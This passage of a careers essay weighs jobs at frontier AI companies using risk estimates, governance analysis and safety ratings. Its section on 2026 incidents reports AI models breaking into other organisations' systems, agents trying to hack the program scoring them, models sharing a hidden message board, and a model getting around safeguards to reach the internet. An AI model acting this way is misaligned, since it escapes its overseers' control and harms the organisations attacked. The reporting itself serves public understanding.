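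Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, and *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates it to February or March. Both dates are months before the first reasoning model came out, so something besides reasoning models may have contributed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* also warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

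Even so, the 2024 claim no longer holds for reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason or program. Someone who took a job in this area in 2025 because it seemed milder than scaling probably worked on the main source of progress. The claim may still hold for lighter work, such as adapting a finished model to one customer's documents.

Pretraining still matters. In 2025, Epoch AI expected companies to return to larger training runs, because they could not keep multiplying post-training at that rate for much more than a year. The two kinds of work also reinforce each other. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* reports that better pretraining made Cursor's later reinforcement learning more effective. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* says the company is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. So neither the pretraining team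 nor the post-training team can excuse its work by pointing to the other.

### Selling, funding and running the company

Staff in product, sales and fundraising don't directly make models more capable, but their work can affect the whole industry. One anonymous adviser objects to anything that makes AI companies look very profitable, because this encourages other people to start their own. Another says that senior jobs in fundraising, or in communications that create hype, do a great deal to increase capabilities and teach few skills that a safety project could use. That adviser would take such a job only at a company whose views on safety they share.

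The investment bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. In the discussion of his *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Paul Christiano (2023), who used to lead a team at OpenAI, guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. He thinks much of the excitement came from the convenient chat window and from the public not knowing how good such models already were. If he is right, designers and product managers brought powerful AI closer without improving the model much.

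Data-centre staff find sites, secure electricity, buy chips and keep them running. Safety researchers also need this computing power, but they use only part of it. The work may matter more now than when computing power went mostly into training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* explains that reasoning models often need many more steps to solve harder problems, and a company pays for those steps each time someone uses the model. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning is approaching its limits, and giving models more time to think is the main kind of scaling left. On his view, people who build data centres help determine what finished models can do. Epoch AI replies that the cost of any fixed level of capability falls quickly.

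These staff can't use the overhang argument to defend their work, because new data centres add to the surplus of computing power. 80,000 Hours makes a similar criticism of OpenAI, which used that argument to defend fast development while its chief executive pursued large ventures in computing hardware.

General operations include recruitment, finance and office management. These jobs help whichever teams they serve, so the same tasks can have different effects. Recruiting security engineers, for example, has quite different effects from recruiting pretraining researchers. 80,000 Hours guesses that operations work is often helpful when it is meant to coordinate a safety team with the rest of the company. An applicant for a general post should ask which teams it will mostly support and whether that could change.

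### Security and dangerous-capability testing

80,000 Hours guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. Security staff control who can access the model weights, look for intruders and limit the damage a dishonest employee could do. A thief who copied the weights could remove the safeguards, and a rival could use the stolen model to catch up. Security therefore slows the spread of AI while also protecting the company's lead. An anonymous adviser who thinks nobody has a plan to survive AGI urges people to choose employers that keep their research closed, which a company can't do without good security.

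Security work is harder to justify for someone who thinks the company itself is the greatest danger. Protecting the weights from thieves doesn't stop the company from releasing a model it can't control, and better security may make investors more willing to fund the next one. Security jobs can also involve different kinds of work. An engineer who protects model weights has a better case than one who mostly keeps customer accounts secure so that the company can sell to banks.

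Dangerous-capability testers try to find out what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. They might test whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. They have to bring out the model's full abilities, because a careless test could miss a skill that a determined criminal would find. If the result is alarming, the company can delay the release or add safeguards, and it can warn others.

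A test reduces risk only if somebody acts on the results. If nobody has the authority to delay a release, testing mostly produces a record that the company checked for risks. Rogero also worries that a company will train its next model to score higher on the test. Testers can make this harder by keeping the tasks away from the teams that train models. They can also do similar work at METR, Apollo Research or the UK AI Security Institute, where nobody's salary depends on the release, although staff inside the company may get earlier and fuller access to the models.

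### Whether alignment work accelerates AI

80,000 Hours recommends jobs in alignment and interpretability, partly because a frontier company can offer stronger models, more computing power and better collaborators. Critics answer that a controllable model is also a better product. Both sides use reinforcement learning from human feedback as their main example.

Christiano worked on the technique at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, and he still thinks that was right. More ambitious alignment methods also depend on training a model to satisfy an overseer. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge which answer is correct. He thinks researchers had to build the simple version before they could study how it fails. It was also hard to interest anyone in fixing a speculative flaw in a method nobody had tried.

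He believes the commercial side effect was small. He thinks that training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well as training it with human feedback, and that companies would have developed the human feedback method sooner or later. He makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on this and on early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. That would put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

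A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT. The critic thought that human feedback was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in capabilities research. Christiano pointed out that OpenAI had trained one recent model on written examples and its successor with human feedback, and that comparisons showed only a modest improvement. The critic cited Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, as apparent evidence that a chatbot without human feedback wasn't a viable product.

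Neither comparison is conclusive. OpenAI may have changed other things between its two models, and the claim about Sydney depends on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained it. Christiano and the critic were closer to agreeing about the money. The critic estimated that total AI investment in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and guessed the increase might bring AGI forward by a week or two. The critic still thought this money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it was aimed directly at AGI.

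To be worth it, the research had to lower the chance of catastrophe by more than it raised it by speeding up AI. If a year's delay would lower that chance by two percentage points, speeding AI up by three days raises it by about 1 in 6,000, and speeding it up by four weeks raises it by about 1 in 650. Someone who thinks that most later alignment methods build on human feedback can easily believe that the research lowered the risk by more than that, but someone who thinks the whole approach will fail with superhuman systems will think it barely lowered the risk at all. Christiano agrees that if the approach couldn't succeed, that would be a powerful argument against his work, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that it can't.

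The critic also remembered people defending the research by claiming that nobody else would have done it. If that is true, they can't excuse its side effects by saying that somebody else would have done the research anyway. Christiano answers that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually. That is a fair reply, but it applies equally to the harm.

Part of the disagreement is about when the most useful safety research happens. Christiano thinks most of it will happen once researchers can study systems close to the dangerous kind, so he worries less about reaching that point a little earlier. One of the anonymous advisers thinks that getting there earlier wastes time humanity needs. In the adviser's example, a problem takes 20 years to solve without an AGI to study and 10 years with one, but humanity will survive for only 5 years after the first AGI appears. Researchers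 can solve half of the problem in those 5 years. The other half takes 10 years of work before AGI appears, and anything that brings AGI closer leaves less time for that work.

Critics also accuse companies of safety-washing, a term with two meanings. The first is presenting a more capable model as a safer one. To test how easily this could happen, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used many language models' scores on common benchmarks to calculate a single measure of general capability, which explained about 70% of the differences in performance. They then compared this measure with scores on safety benchmarks, and *The bitter lesson for AI safety research* reports a high correlation for around half of those benchmarks. A company could raise its score on one of these just by training a larger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

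The study is about benchmarks, so it doesn't show that half of safety research is worthless. A property can improve with scale and still matter. If larger models make fewer factual errors, for instance, their users are better off. But researchers working on a property that improves with every new model anyway should ask what their own work adds. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that scale doesn't solve.

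The second meaning is work that makes a company look safer than it is, as in Rogero's charge that safety teams excuse further scaling. This is harder to measure. A company that only wanted a good reputation would have cheaper ways to get one than paying people to publish evidence that its products might be dangerous. But this research also impresses idealistic engineers the company wants to hire. Even sound work can do harm. One of the advisers warns that a real safety improvement can hide signs of a later problem or persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

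So a role isn't acceptable just because it is labeled "alignment." Christiano himself says improving human feedback isn't automatically good, and each project needs an argument that it addresses an important failure. He is enthusiastic about training models to answer correctly where people can't easily check, and about creating small, contained examples of models that deceive their overseers. A project that only makes a chatbot follow instructions more smoothly has a weaker case. For interpretability, it also matters whether the researcher needs to be inside the company, since another adviser says much of this work doesn't require the most capable models.

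### Model character, policy and communications

People who work on a model's character decide how it should behave in situations its instructions don't cover. They might write down how honest it should be with a user who wants flattery, or when it should refuse a request, and then help train the model to behave that way. Carlsmith took a job of this kind at Anthropic. If a company eventually gives its models a lot of independence, their character could matter as much as any other safeguard. It already affects millions of ordinary conversations, including those with people who are lonely or unwell.

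A pleasant character is also good for business. Cursor improved its model's communication style because it found that this made the model more useful in practice, and it doesn't describe the change as safety work. The clearest sign of a character job's purpose is what happens when honesty and popularity conflict. If users prefer a model that agrees with them, a character researcher who can persuade the company not to ship it is doing safety work, while one who always loses that argument is doing product work.

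Policy staff may write the company's safety rules or deal with governments. 80,000 Hours thinks they often do useful work and that AI companies played an important part in the American executive order on safe AI. It also warns of a conflict of interest, because companies are helping to shape the rules for themselves and their competitors. The same department may employ an adviser who persuades the company to accept outside inspection, which may greatly reduce the risk, and a lobbyist who weakens a law on inspection, which increases it. Before accepting a job, an applicant can read what the company has told lawmakers about recent bills and consider whether they would have been willing to sign it.

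80,000 Hours contrasts communications with security, because the value of communications work depends on how good the company is. A press officer might explain a safety finding clearly to the public, but will probably also have to promote the next model. Someone who doesn't want to help the company grow will find this job hard to justify, even if everything they write is true.

### Taking a capabilities job to gain skills

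Some people who want to work on safety consider taking a capabilities job first, as training. In 2023, 80,000 Hours published anonymous advice about such jobs. It had asked the 22 people it thought best informed, and 11 answered. By a rough count, three largely oppose capabilities work, and a fourth is sceptical by default. Three are broadly open to it, three say it depends on the project or the person, and the last defends only safety research that also advances capabilities. 80,000 Hours chose people it knew disagreed, so these numbers don't measure how common each view is.

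Those who are open to junior capabilities work think that one junior employee adds little to capabilities and learns a lot. Frontier companies are among the best places to learn how people build advanced AI, and they provide contacts and a strong credential. One adviser thinks this makes the job worthwhile for someone early in their career, even on many views that consider capabilities work quite harmful.

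Opponents answer that the direct harm of capabilities work outweighs its indirect benefits. One thinks that this work hastens the destruction of everything, and that learning about the field or influencing colleagues can't make up for it. A milder opponent says that a talented person who chooses safety work over capabilities work helps in two ways, by leaving more time to make AI safe and by using that time well.

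Several advisers attach conditions to capabilities work. One favours a capabilities job for learning if the person keeps friends who worry about AI and keeps reading about the risks, but would take one to influence the company only if the job were very senior. Another thinks that good relations between the leading companies matter most, and would accept capabilities work from someone who improves those relations. In this adviser's example, an honest employee might reduce the probability that one company assigns to betrayal by a rival by one percentage point. A tenth of a point might be too little to justify the job, and ten points would be more than enough. The adviser tells anyone who can't judge such effects to stay out of capabilities research.

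The skills argument depends on what a person does after the training. Suppose a programmer has ten years before powerful AI arrives. Suppose also, to use invented figures, that a year of capabilities work adds 1 unit of risk, and a year of safety work removes 2 units, or 3 if she has first spent two years on capabilities at a frontier company. If she trains there and then switches to safety work, she removes a net 8 × 3 − 2 = 22 units, slightly more than the 10 × 2 = 20 she would remove by doing safety work elsewhere from the start.

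If powerful AI arrives in five years instead, training first removes only 3 × 3 − 2 = 7 units, and starting on safety immediately removes 10. The ten-year plan also fails if she might never switch. Let *q* be the chance that she does, and suppose that otherwise she stays in capabilities for all ten years. Training first is then better only if

22*q* − 10(1 − *q*) > 20

which requires *q* to be above about 94%. She has more reason to take the job if no safety employer will hire her without the experience and her alternative has no effect on the risk. In that case any *q* above about 31% is enough. One of the advisers who favours such jobs warns that people get comfortable, keep being promoted and never quite move to safety.

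80,000 Hours is wary of the argument because people can use it to justify unethical acts, but doesn't reject it. It recommends looking hard for another way to learn. A person can get relevant skills in a university research group, at a large technology firm, or at a company that applies AI to medicine without building frontier models. One adviser suggests that people considering a frontier company ask about its safety teams before assuming that only capabilities jobs are available. Another would avoid working on AGI bottlenecks just to learn, but tells students not to worry because the vast majority of student projects don't end up mattering much.

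### Placing a borderline job

Many jobs fall between the categories. An applicant can start by asking what the company uses the team's output for. A manager who can name a release the team delayed or a safeguard it added gives much better evidence than one who only says the team "works on safety". The team matters more here than the company's reputation. One of the anonymous advisers points out that some heavily criticised companies have teams that care about alignment, and that some companies known for safety have large teams accelerating capabilities.

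Publishing makes some research more beneficial and other research more harmful. If a team finds that a common training method teaches models to deceive, other developers need to know. If it finds a cheaper way to train a large model, publishing the method lets every rival use it. Some results have both effects, such as a technique that makes models more reliable and more useful. The team may be able to publish the evidence of a problem and hold back the part that would mainly help others build stronger models. The applicant should ask who decides what to publish, and whether the company has ever blocked publication of an embarrassing result.

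A job can also change after the person accepts it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles instead. It advises employees to notice when their work no longer has the effect they wanted. Before signing, an applicant can ask who sets the team's goals, how often people have moved to product teams, and whether they could refuse such a move. A change of role can also help. One adviser expects that a fair share of people in capabilities jobs could shift their work towards safety.

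The last thing to check is whether the title matches the tasks. Suppose a company advertises for a "safeguards engineer" to train a model to refuse help with biological weapons while still answering ordinary biology questions. Both goals are legitimate, since a model that refuses everything would be useless to doctors. But in the interview, the engineer learns that the team's last three projects all responded to customer complaints about refusals, and that the team judges its success mainly by how many of those customers renew their contracts. She would be doing product work under a safety title. The title would be accurate if the team instead measured how often expert testers could still get dangerous instructions out of the model, and could hold back a release when they succeeded too often.

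## Which companies pass the test

How much an applicant needs to trust a frontier AI company depends on the job. Protecting model weights from thieves makes people safer even at a careless company, but selling subscriptions does good only if the world is better off when the company succeeds.

The security engineer removed a 5 in 10 million chance of catastrophe by protecting the weights, and added a 1 in 10 million chance by helping her company grow. More generally,

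net risk removed = *D* − *G* × *k*

where *D* is the risk that the work removes at any company, *G* is how much the work helps the company grow, and *k* is the risk that each unit of growth adds. If a company is so careful that its growth makes the world safer, *k* is negative. For the engineer, *D* is 5 and *G* is 1. Suppose a salesperson removes no risk directly but helps the company grow twice as much, so that *D* is 0 and *G* is 2.

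| Effect of each unit of growth, per 10 million | Net risk the engineer removes | Net risk the salesperson removes |
|---|---|---|
| Removes 1 (*k* = −1) | 6 | 2 |
| Adds 1 (*k* = 1) | 4 | −2 |
| Adds 4 (*k* = 4) | 1 | −8 |

The engineer does more harm than good only if the company's growth is over five times as dangerous as she assumed. Whether the salesperson does more harm than good depends entirely on whether *k* is above or below zero. *D* also varies somewhat between companies, since nobody can protect the weights if managers keep rejecting the necessary changes as too slow. But the engineer can find that out by asking about one team, while the salesperson has to judge the whole company.

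80,000 Hours points out that a company's conduct also affects its rivals. A careless company can make disregard for safety normal across the industry, while a careful one may set an example. Anthropic's 2023 safety framework, its published rules on safeguards for more dangerous models, seems to have led OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own. To tell whether a company is careful, applicants should look at what it spends and gives up for safety, not just what it announces. Its employees will mostly be honest, but they work there partly because they believe in its decisions.

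### Whether it keeps costly promises

OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. In spring 2024 several senior safety staff left, citing a lack of support, and the team had reportedly not received the promised computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team. This was more than two years ago, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI today. But it suggests a researcher considering any company should ask how much computing power the team they would join used last month, whatever the company has announced.

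Anthropic had pledged in its framework to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped this pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies by outside experts, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. One of the experts, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, told the institute that companies now plan to release new systems even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe.

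One defense of Anthropic's change is Karnofsky's argument that dropping out of the race would only help the company's rivals. Withdrawing a promise in advance is also more honest than breaking it in a crisis. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the pledge, and a company that withdraws a promise as it becomes harder to keep gives applicants a reason to discount its other promises. The new rule also fails Rogero's test of whether a company would stop scaling if its safety efforts were failing, because whether Anthropic would stop now depends on how far behind its rivals are.

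By mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a pause if companies in several countries, including China, stopped together on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first. In September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic would let in outside evaluators on its own but would slow down only if the whole industry did. He also read the core business plan as getting AI to build better AI.

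A month later, Anthropic did slow down somewhat on its own. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model until at least January to improve safety and security. It will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security during the delay, and that more than 100 other employees will follow. Smaller research projects continue. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

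Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that none of this proves much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus about a delay of more than a month, so the announcement was only partly new. The 14-day rule exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches still believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

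The delay is therefore slight evidence in Anthropic's favour. Anthropic probably lost something by it, but it lasts only weeks, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that chief executive Dario Amodei presents such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Longer delays are better evidence. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for about six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. He also says it held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably lost much of a several-month lead. Both accounts of the motive come from him. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it hurts the company, and sometimes doesn't.

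### Who can overrule the chief executive

A company's promises are more credible if somebody can enforce them against the person in charge. OpenAI's nonprofit board tried to do this in November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for allegedly being dishonest. Employees threatened to leave, Altman returned, and most of the directors left the board. They had the legal power to remove him, but couldn't keep him out against the wishes of the staff.

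The Future of Life Institute still sees gaps at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but leadership can override it. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could stop a release without senior executives' agreement.

Anthropic's arrangement is more elaborate. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the company created five classes of shares and put only one of them on sale. Three of the classes matter most for control:

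- A Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company.
- The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. The Financial Express explains that each founder has one vote on how to use this block.
- Public investors share the other 49.9%.

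NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* concludes that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to replace directors, who could then replace him.

### The dispute over Anthropic's governance

Critics see this structure as a reason not to trust Anthropic. Mowshowitz's most serious objection is that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees support them. The trust would then be weakest in a disagreement with a popular chief executive, when it most needed to act. He also thinks the trust looks designed for ordinary good governance rather than for AI safety. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used an exemption in the stock exchange's rules to put Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister, on the board's nominations and governance committee. The two members of the board's safety and risk committee are the chief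 executive of a drug company and a former White House official.

Some of the distrust is older than the listing. People who follow Anthropic closely have complained that its leaders gave the impression that it would not push the frontier of capabilities, and then it did. Some of these critics don't think pushing the frontier was a mistake. Someone can believe that the decision made the world safer and also that the leaders were dishonest or careless in what they had said before.

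Anthropic's defenders can reply that a company has to answer to somebody, and that shareholders who want quick profits would be worse than the founders. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, even if the share price suffers. Amodei can't cast the founders' votes alone. A stronger trust might not be safer, since trustees can make bad decisions too.

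In a statement quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic also argues that others will build powerful AI anyway, and calls its own work "a calculated bet". Amodei describes the strategy as a "race to the top", in which good practices spread because other companies want the same recruits. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them. Mowshowitz accepts that this works to some extent, but thinks that even the industry's best practices are badly inadequate, and that a company can set an example without leading the technical race.

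These replies make the founders' control look better than control by investors, but they don't make it a check on the founders. An applicant who trusts the seven people has little to worry about for now, but the share structure doesn't offer much protection if those people are wrong.

A new employee would also become part of the structure, and employees' beliefs matter if the founders need their support to overrule the trust. Lotz mentions an Axios report that some Anthropic staff expect humanity to hand over authority safely to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputes the reporting and rejects the idea that humanity should hand over authority.

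### What outsiders may inspect

Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about the risks of its models. But Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei concedes "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay Ball discusses, that Anthropic has tried to put caution before speed, but readers can't check this from documents that Anthropic selects.

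His remedy is embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has agreed to accept them whether or not its rivals do, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company, much as supervisors work inside large banks. This would be considerably better than relying on published reports, because an evaluator could see test results the company would have left out. An applicant can ask whether the evaluators have started work, who pays them, and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes.

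Outsiders can already compare how willing companies are to answer questions. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai completed the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey. Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not, and xAI failed to answer for the first time since the institute's index began. The institute's reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because it works with a range of outside testers.

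### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI models from four companies broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. A timeline in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* shows how differently the public learned of each case.

| Company | What its models broke into | How the case became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The AI company Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intrusion in July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause about a week later |
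| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and announced the result in July |
| Meta | Another company | In August, Meta blamed a misconfiguration during testing by an outside firm |
| Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed the attacks in September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal |

Anthropic ranks best in this comparison because it searched its own records and published what it found, while Google ranks worst because it spoke only after a newspaper asked. But the number of break-ins is weak evidence of which company is safer, since a company that never checks its test records will have none to report. The absence of xAI and Mistral from the list therefore isn't reassuring.

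The OpenAI case was the most alarming. A large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that scored their performance. Mowshowitz adds in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models OpenAI was training had shared what amounted to a message board for months, and that OpenAI noticed only after the attack.

Both companies then paused some of their work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until late August.

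OpenAI had to stop again within weeks, after an internal model got around its safeguards in September and gained unauthorised internet access. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, which it says put it at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI also gave up the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions.

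OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model was expensive, and it is some of the best evidence in the company's favour since its superalignment team closed. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they could stop for a few weeks, which is half of what Rogero's test requires. They were much worse at noticing that something was wrong. OpenAI relied on a victim to detect the first attack, and its improved safeguards had failed by September. Anthropic found its own break-ins only by searching old records. A security engineer might see these failures as a reason to take the job, since the companies plainly need help, but they also give a salesperson reason to doubt that faster growth is safe.

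### Military, surveillance and advertising customers

Some applicants care more about who will use the product than about extinction. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually dropped their bans on military use. They now seek defence partnerships, as do xAI and Mistral. The United States alleges that Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have military ties, which both companies deny.

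Anthropic's record shows how hard it is to judge a company by its rules. It refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because it was worried about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and it lost the contract. 80,000 Hours tells applicants to look for costly decisions like this one. Later, an interviewer asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's red lines, because a human had made the final decision.

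If the company can't see how a customer uses a model, it can't know whether the customer is following the rules. A human who approves targets quickly on a model's advice may also add little protection. So an applicant who objects to military use should ask what the contract forbids and what the company can see after a sale. An applicant who objects to surveillance should ask the same questions, because a limit on domestic surveillance may still allow a government to use the model to watch people in other countries.

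Someone who negotiates a defence contract is much closer to these uses than someone who studies whether models deceive their users, though a strict pacifist might refuse both jobs.

Advertising is a milder concern, but it affects many more people. Google and Meta earn most of their revenue from it. Such companies gain when users spend longer with their products and reveal more about themselves, and a chatbot can encourage both by flattering lonely people. Employees who shape a model's character are therefore likely to face a sharper conflict between honesty and popularity there.

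### What the ratings add

Few applicants have time to investigate every company, so independent ratings are a useful start. The most detailed recent one is the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards on the American A-to-F scale, where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2. Each expert graded only some areas. The institute averaged the grades within each area, then averaged the six areas. The table leaves out the Chinese companies, which scored between 0.47 and 0.88 overall.

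| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D− | F |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | F | F |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D− |
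| Overall | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) | F (0.33) |

The large gaps probably reflect real differences between the companies. Bias would have to be very large to explain why Anthropic scores four times as high as xAI. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind are only 0.27 points apart, and a different seven experts might have reversed their order.

The index has several weaknesses. The evidence stops on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the July break-ins or the pauses that followed. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, and the institute can't verify their claims or easily tell bad practice from poor disclosure. The institute also couldn't grade how much they spend on protecting model weights, which a security engineer would want to know. The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and endorsed a 2025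 statement on superintelligence. A company could reasonably decline to endorse that statement and still be open about its risks.

The low marks at the top matter more than the ranking. Anthropic leads with only a C+, and no company gets more than a D+ for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The experts called those efforts "entirely inadequate". Someone who wants a sales or fundraising job has to believe that the company's growth makes the world safer. Being better than xAI doesn't show that, so they need a further argument, such as Karnofsky's claim that a careful company at the frontier improves the behaviour of the others. Someone applying to test models for dangerous abilities needs less justification, and a C+ for risk assessment suggests that the leading companies at least run serious tests.

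### The case for joining a careless company

80,000 Hours advises people who worry about catastrophe to prefer a company that acknowledges the danger and has teams working on it. Buck Shlegeris, who works at Redwood Research on methods for controlling untrustworthy AI, suggests in *Ten people on the inside* (2025) that concerned staff may matter more at companies where such teams barely exist.

He imagines a company in a great hurry. Its leaders sometimes talk about the risks of AI, but they don't take seriously the possibility that a model might scheme against them. Ten employees do take it seriously, but they have little influence, and the company tolerates them only while that is easier than firing them. He sometimes imagines them having 3% of the company's computing power. Anything they introduce must use few resources and not slow anyone else down, or their colleagues will remove it.

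Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could still reduce the risk substantially. They could gather evidence of danger, make it harder for a model to escape, and do alignment research aimed at producing a model that is safer to rely on. Researchers at other organisations could help by developing methods that the ten could use with few resources. Depending on their skills, he usually advises safety staff not to leave a company that has very few of them. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where so many people would introduce reasonable safeguards that one more adds much less.

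Suppose each doubling of a company's safety staff removes the same amount of risk. One more person then reduces risk about 30 times as much on a team of 10 as on a team of 300. If the careless company has the team of 10 but adopts only a tenth of what it proposes, the advantage shrinks to a factor of three, and if the company adopts nothing, the advantage disappears.

Several people who replied to Shlegeris doubted that such a company would adopt many safety measures. One, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost every useful safety measure disrupts other people's work, although monitoring the company's internal use of its models might disrupt it very little. The same critic thought the team would probably get closer to 0.3% of the company's computing power. Another noted that 3% would probably be more than OpenAI had promised its superalignment team, since that promise covered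 only the computing power OpenAI had at the time, spread over four years. Others warned that the company might keep the ten away from its most important project, block their publications, or decide never to hire such people again. Shlegeris agreed that some of the ten would need more drive and political skill than most safety researchers have.

The argument therefore depends on how much freedom the team would have. It might apply at xAI, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That could mean the first few safety hires would make an enormous difference, or that the company wouldn't let them make any. An applicant could ask to speak to someone who has tried to do safety work there, and find out which of their proposals are still in use.

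Shlegeris's argument applies only to people who would spend their time reducing the danger. 80,000 Hours doesn't think the hope of influencing a company's culture should be a major reason to take a job. If an eleventh person joins the same company to train its models, hoping to improve its culture, the ten people working to reduce the danger have a more powerful model to contain.

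## Whether you are free to judge and to leave

Of two engineers who accept the same job at the same company, only one may be right to do so. Suppose a security job removes 2 units of risk a year, and after two years the company moves the team to product work, where the job adds 3 units a year (these figures are invented). An engineer who notices the change and resigns at once has removed 4 units, while a colleague who stays two more years, until her last shares vest, has added 2 units overall.

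If an engineer has good reason to expect that she would stay at a company too long, she should count the harm of those extra years before she accepts the job, even though she could resign. Philosophers disagree about such cases. In an example that Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is the best person to review a book, but if he agrees to do it, he will never write the review. Possibilists think he should agree, since he could agree and then write it, while actualists think he should decline, since he wouldn't. The actualist answer is more convincing when other people bear the risk, because the engineer's ability to leave doesn't make them any safer if she stays.

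### What leaving costs

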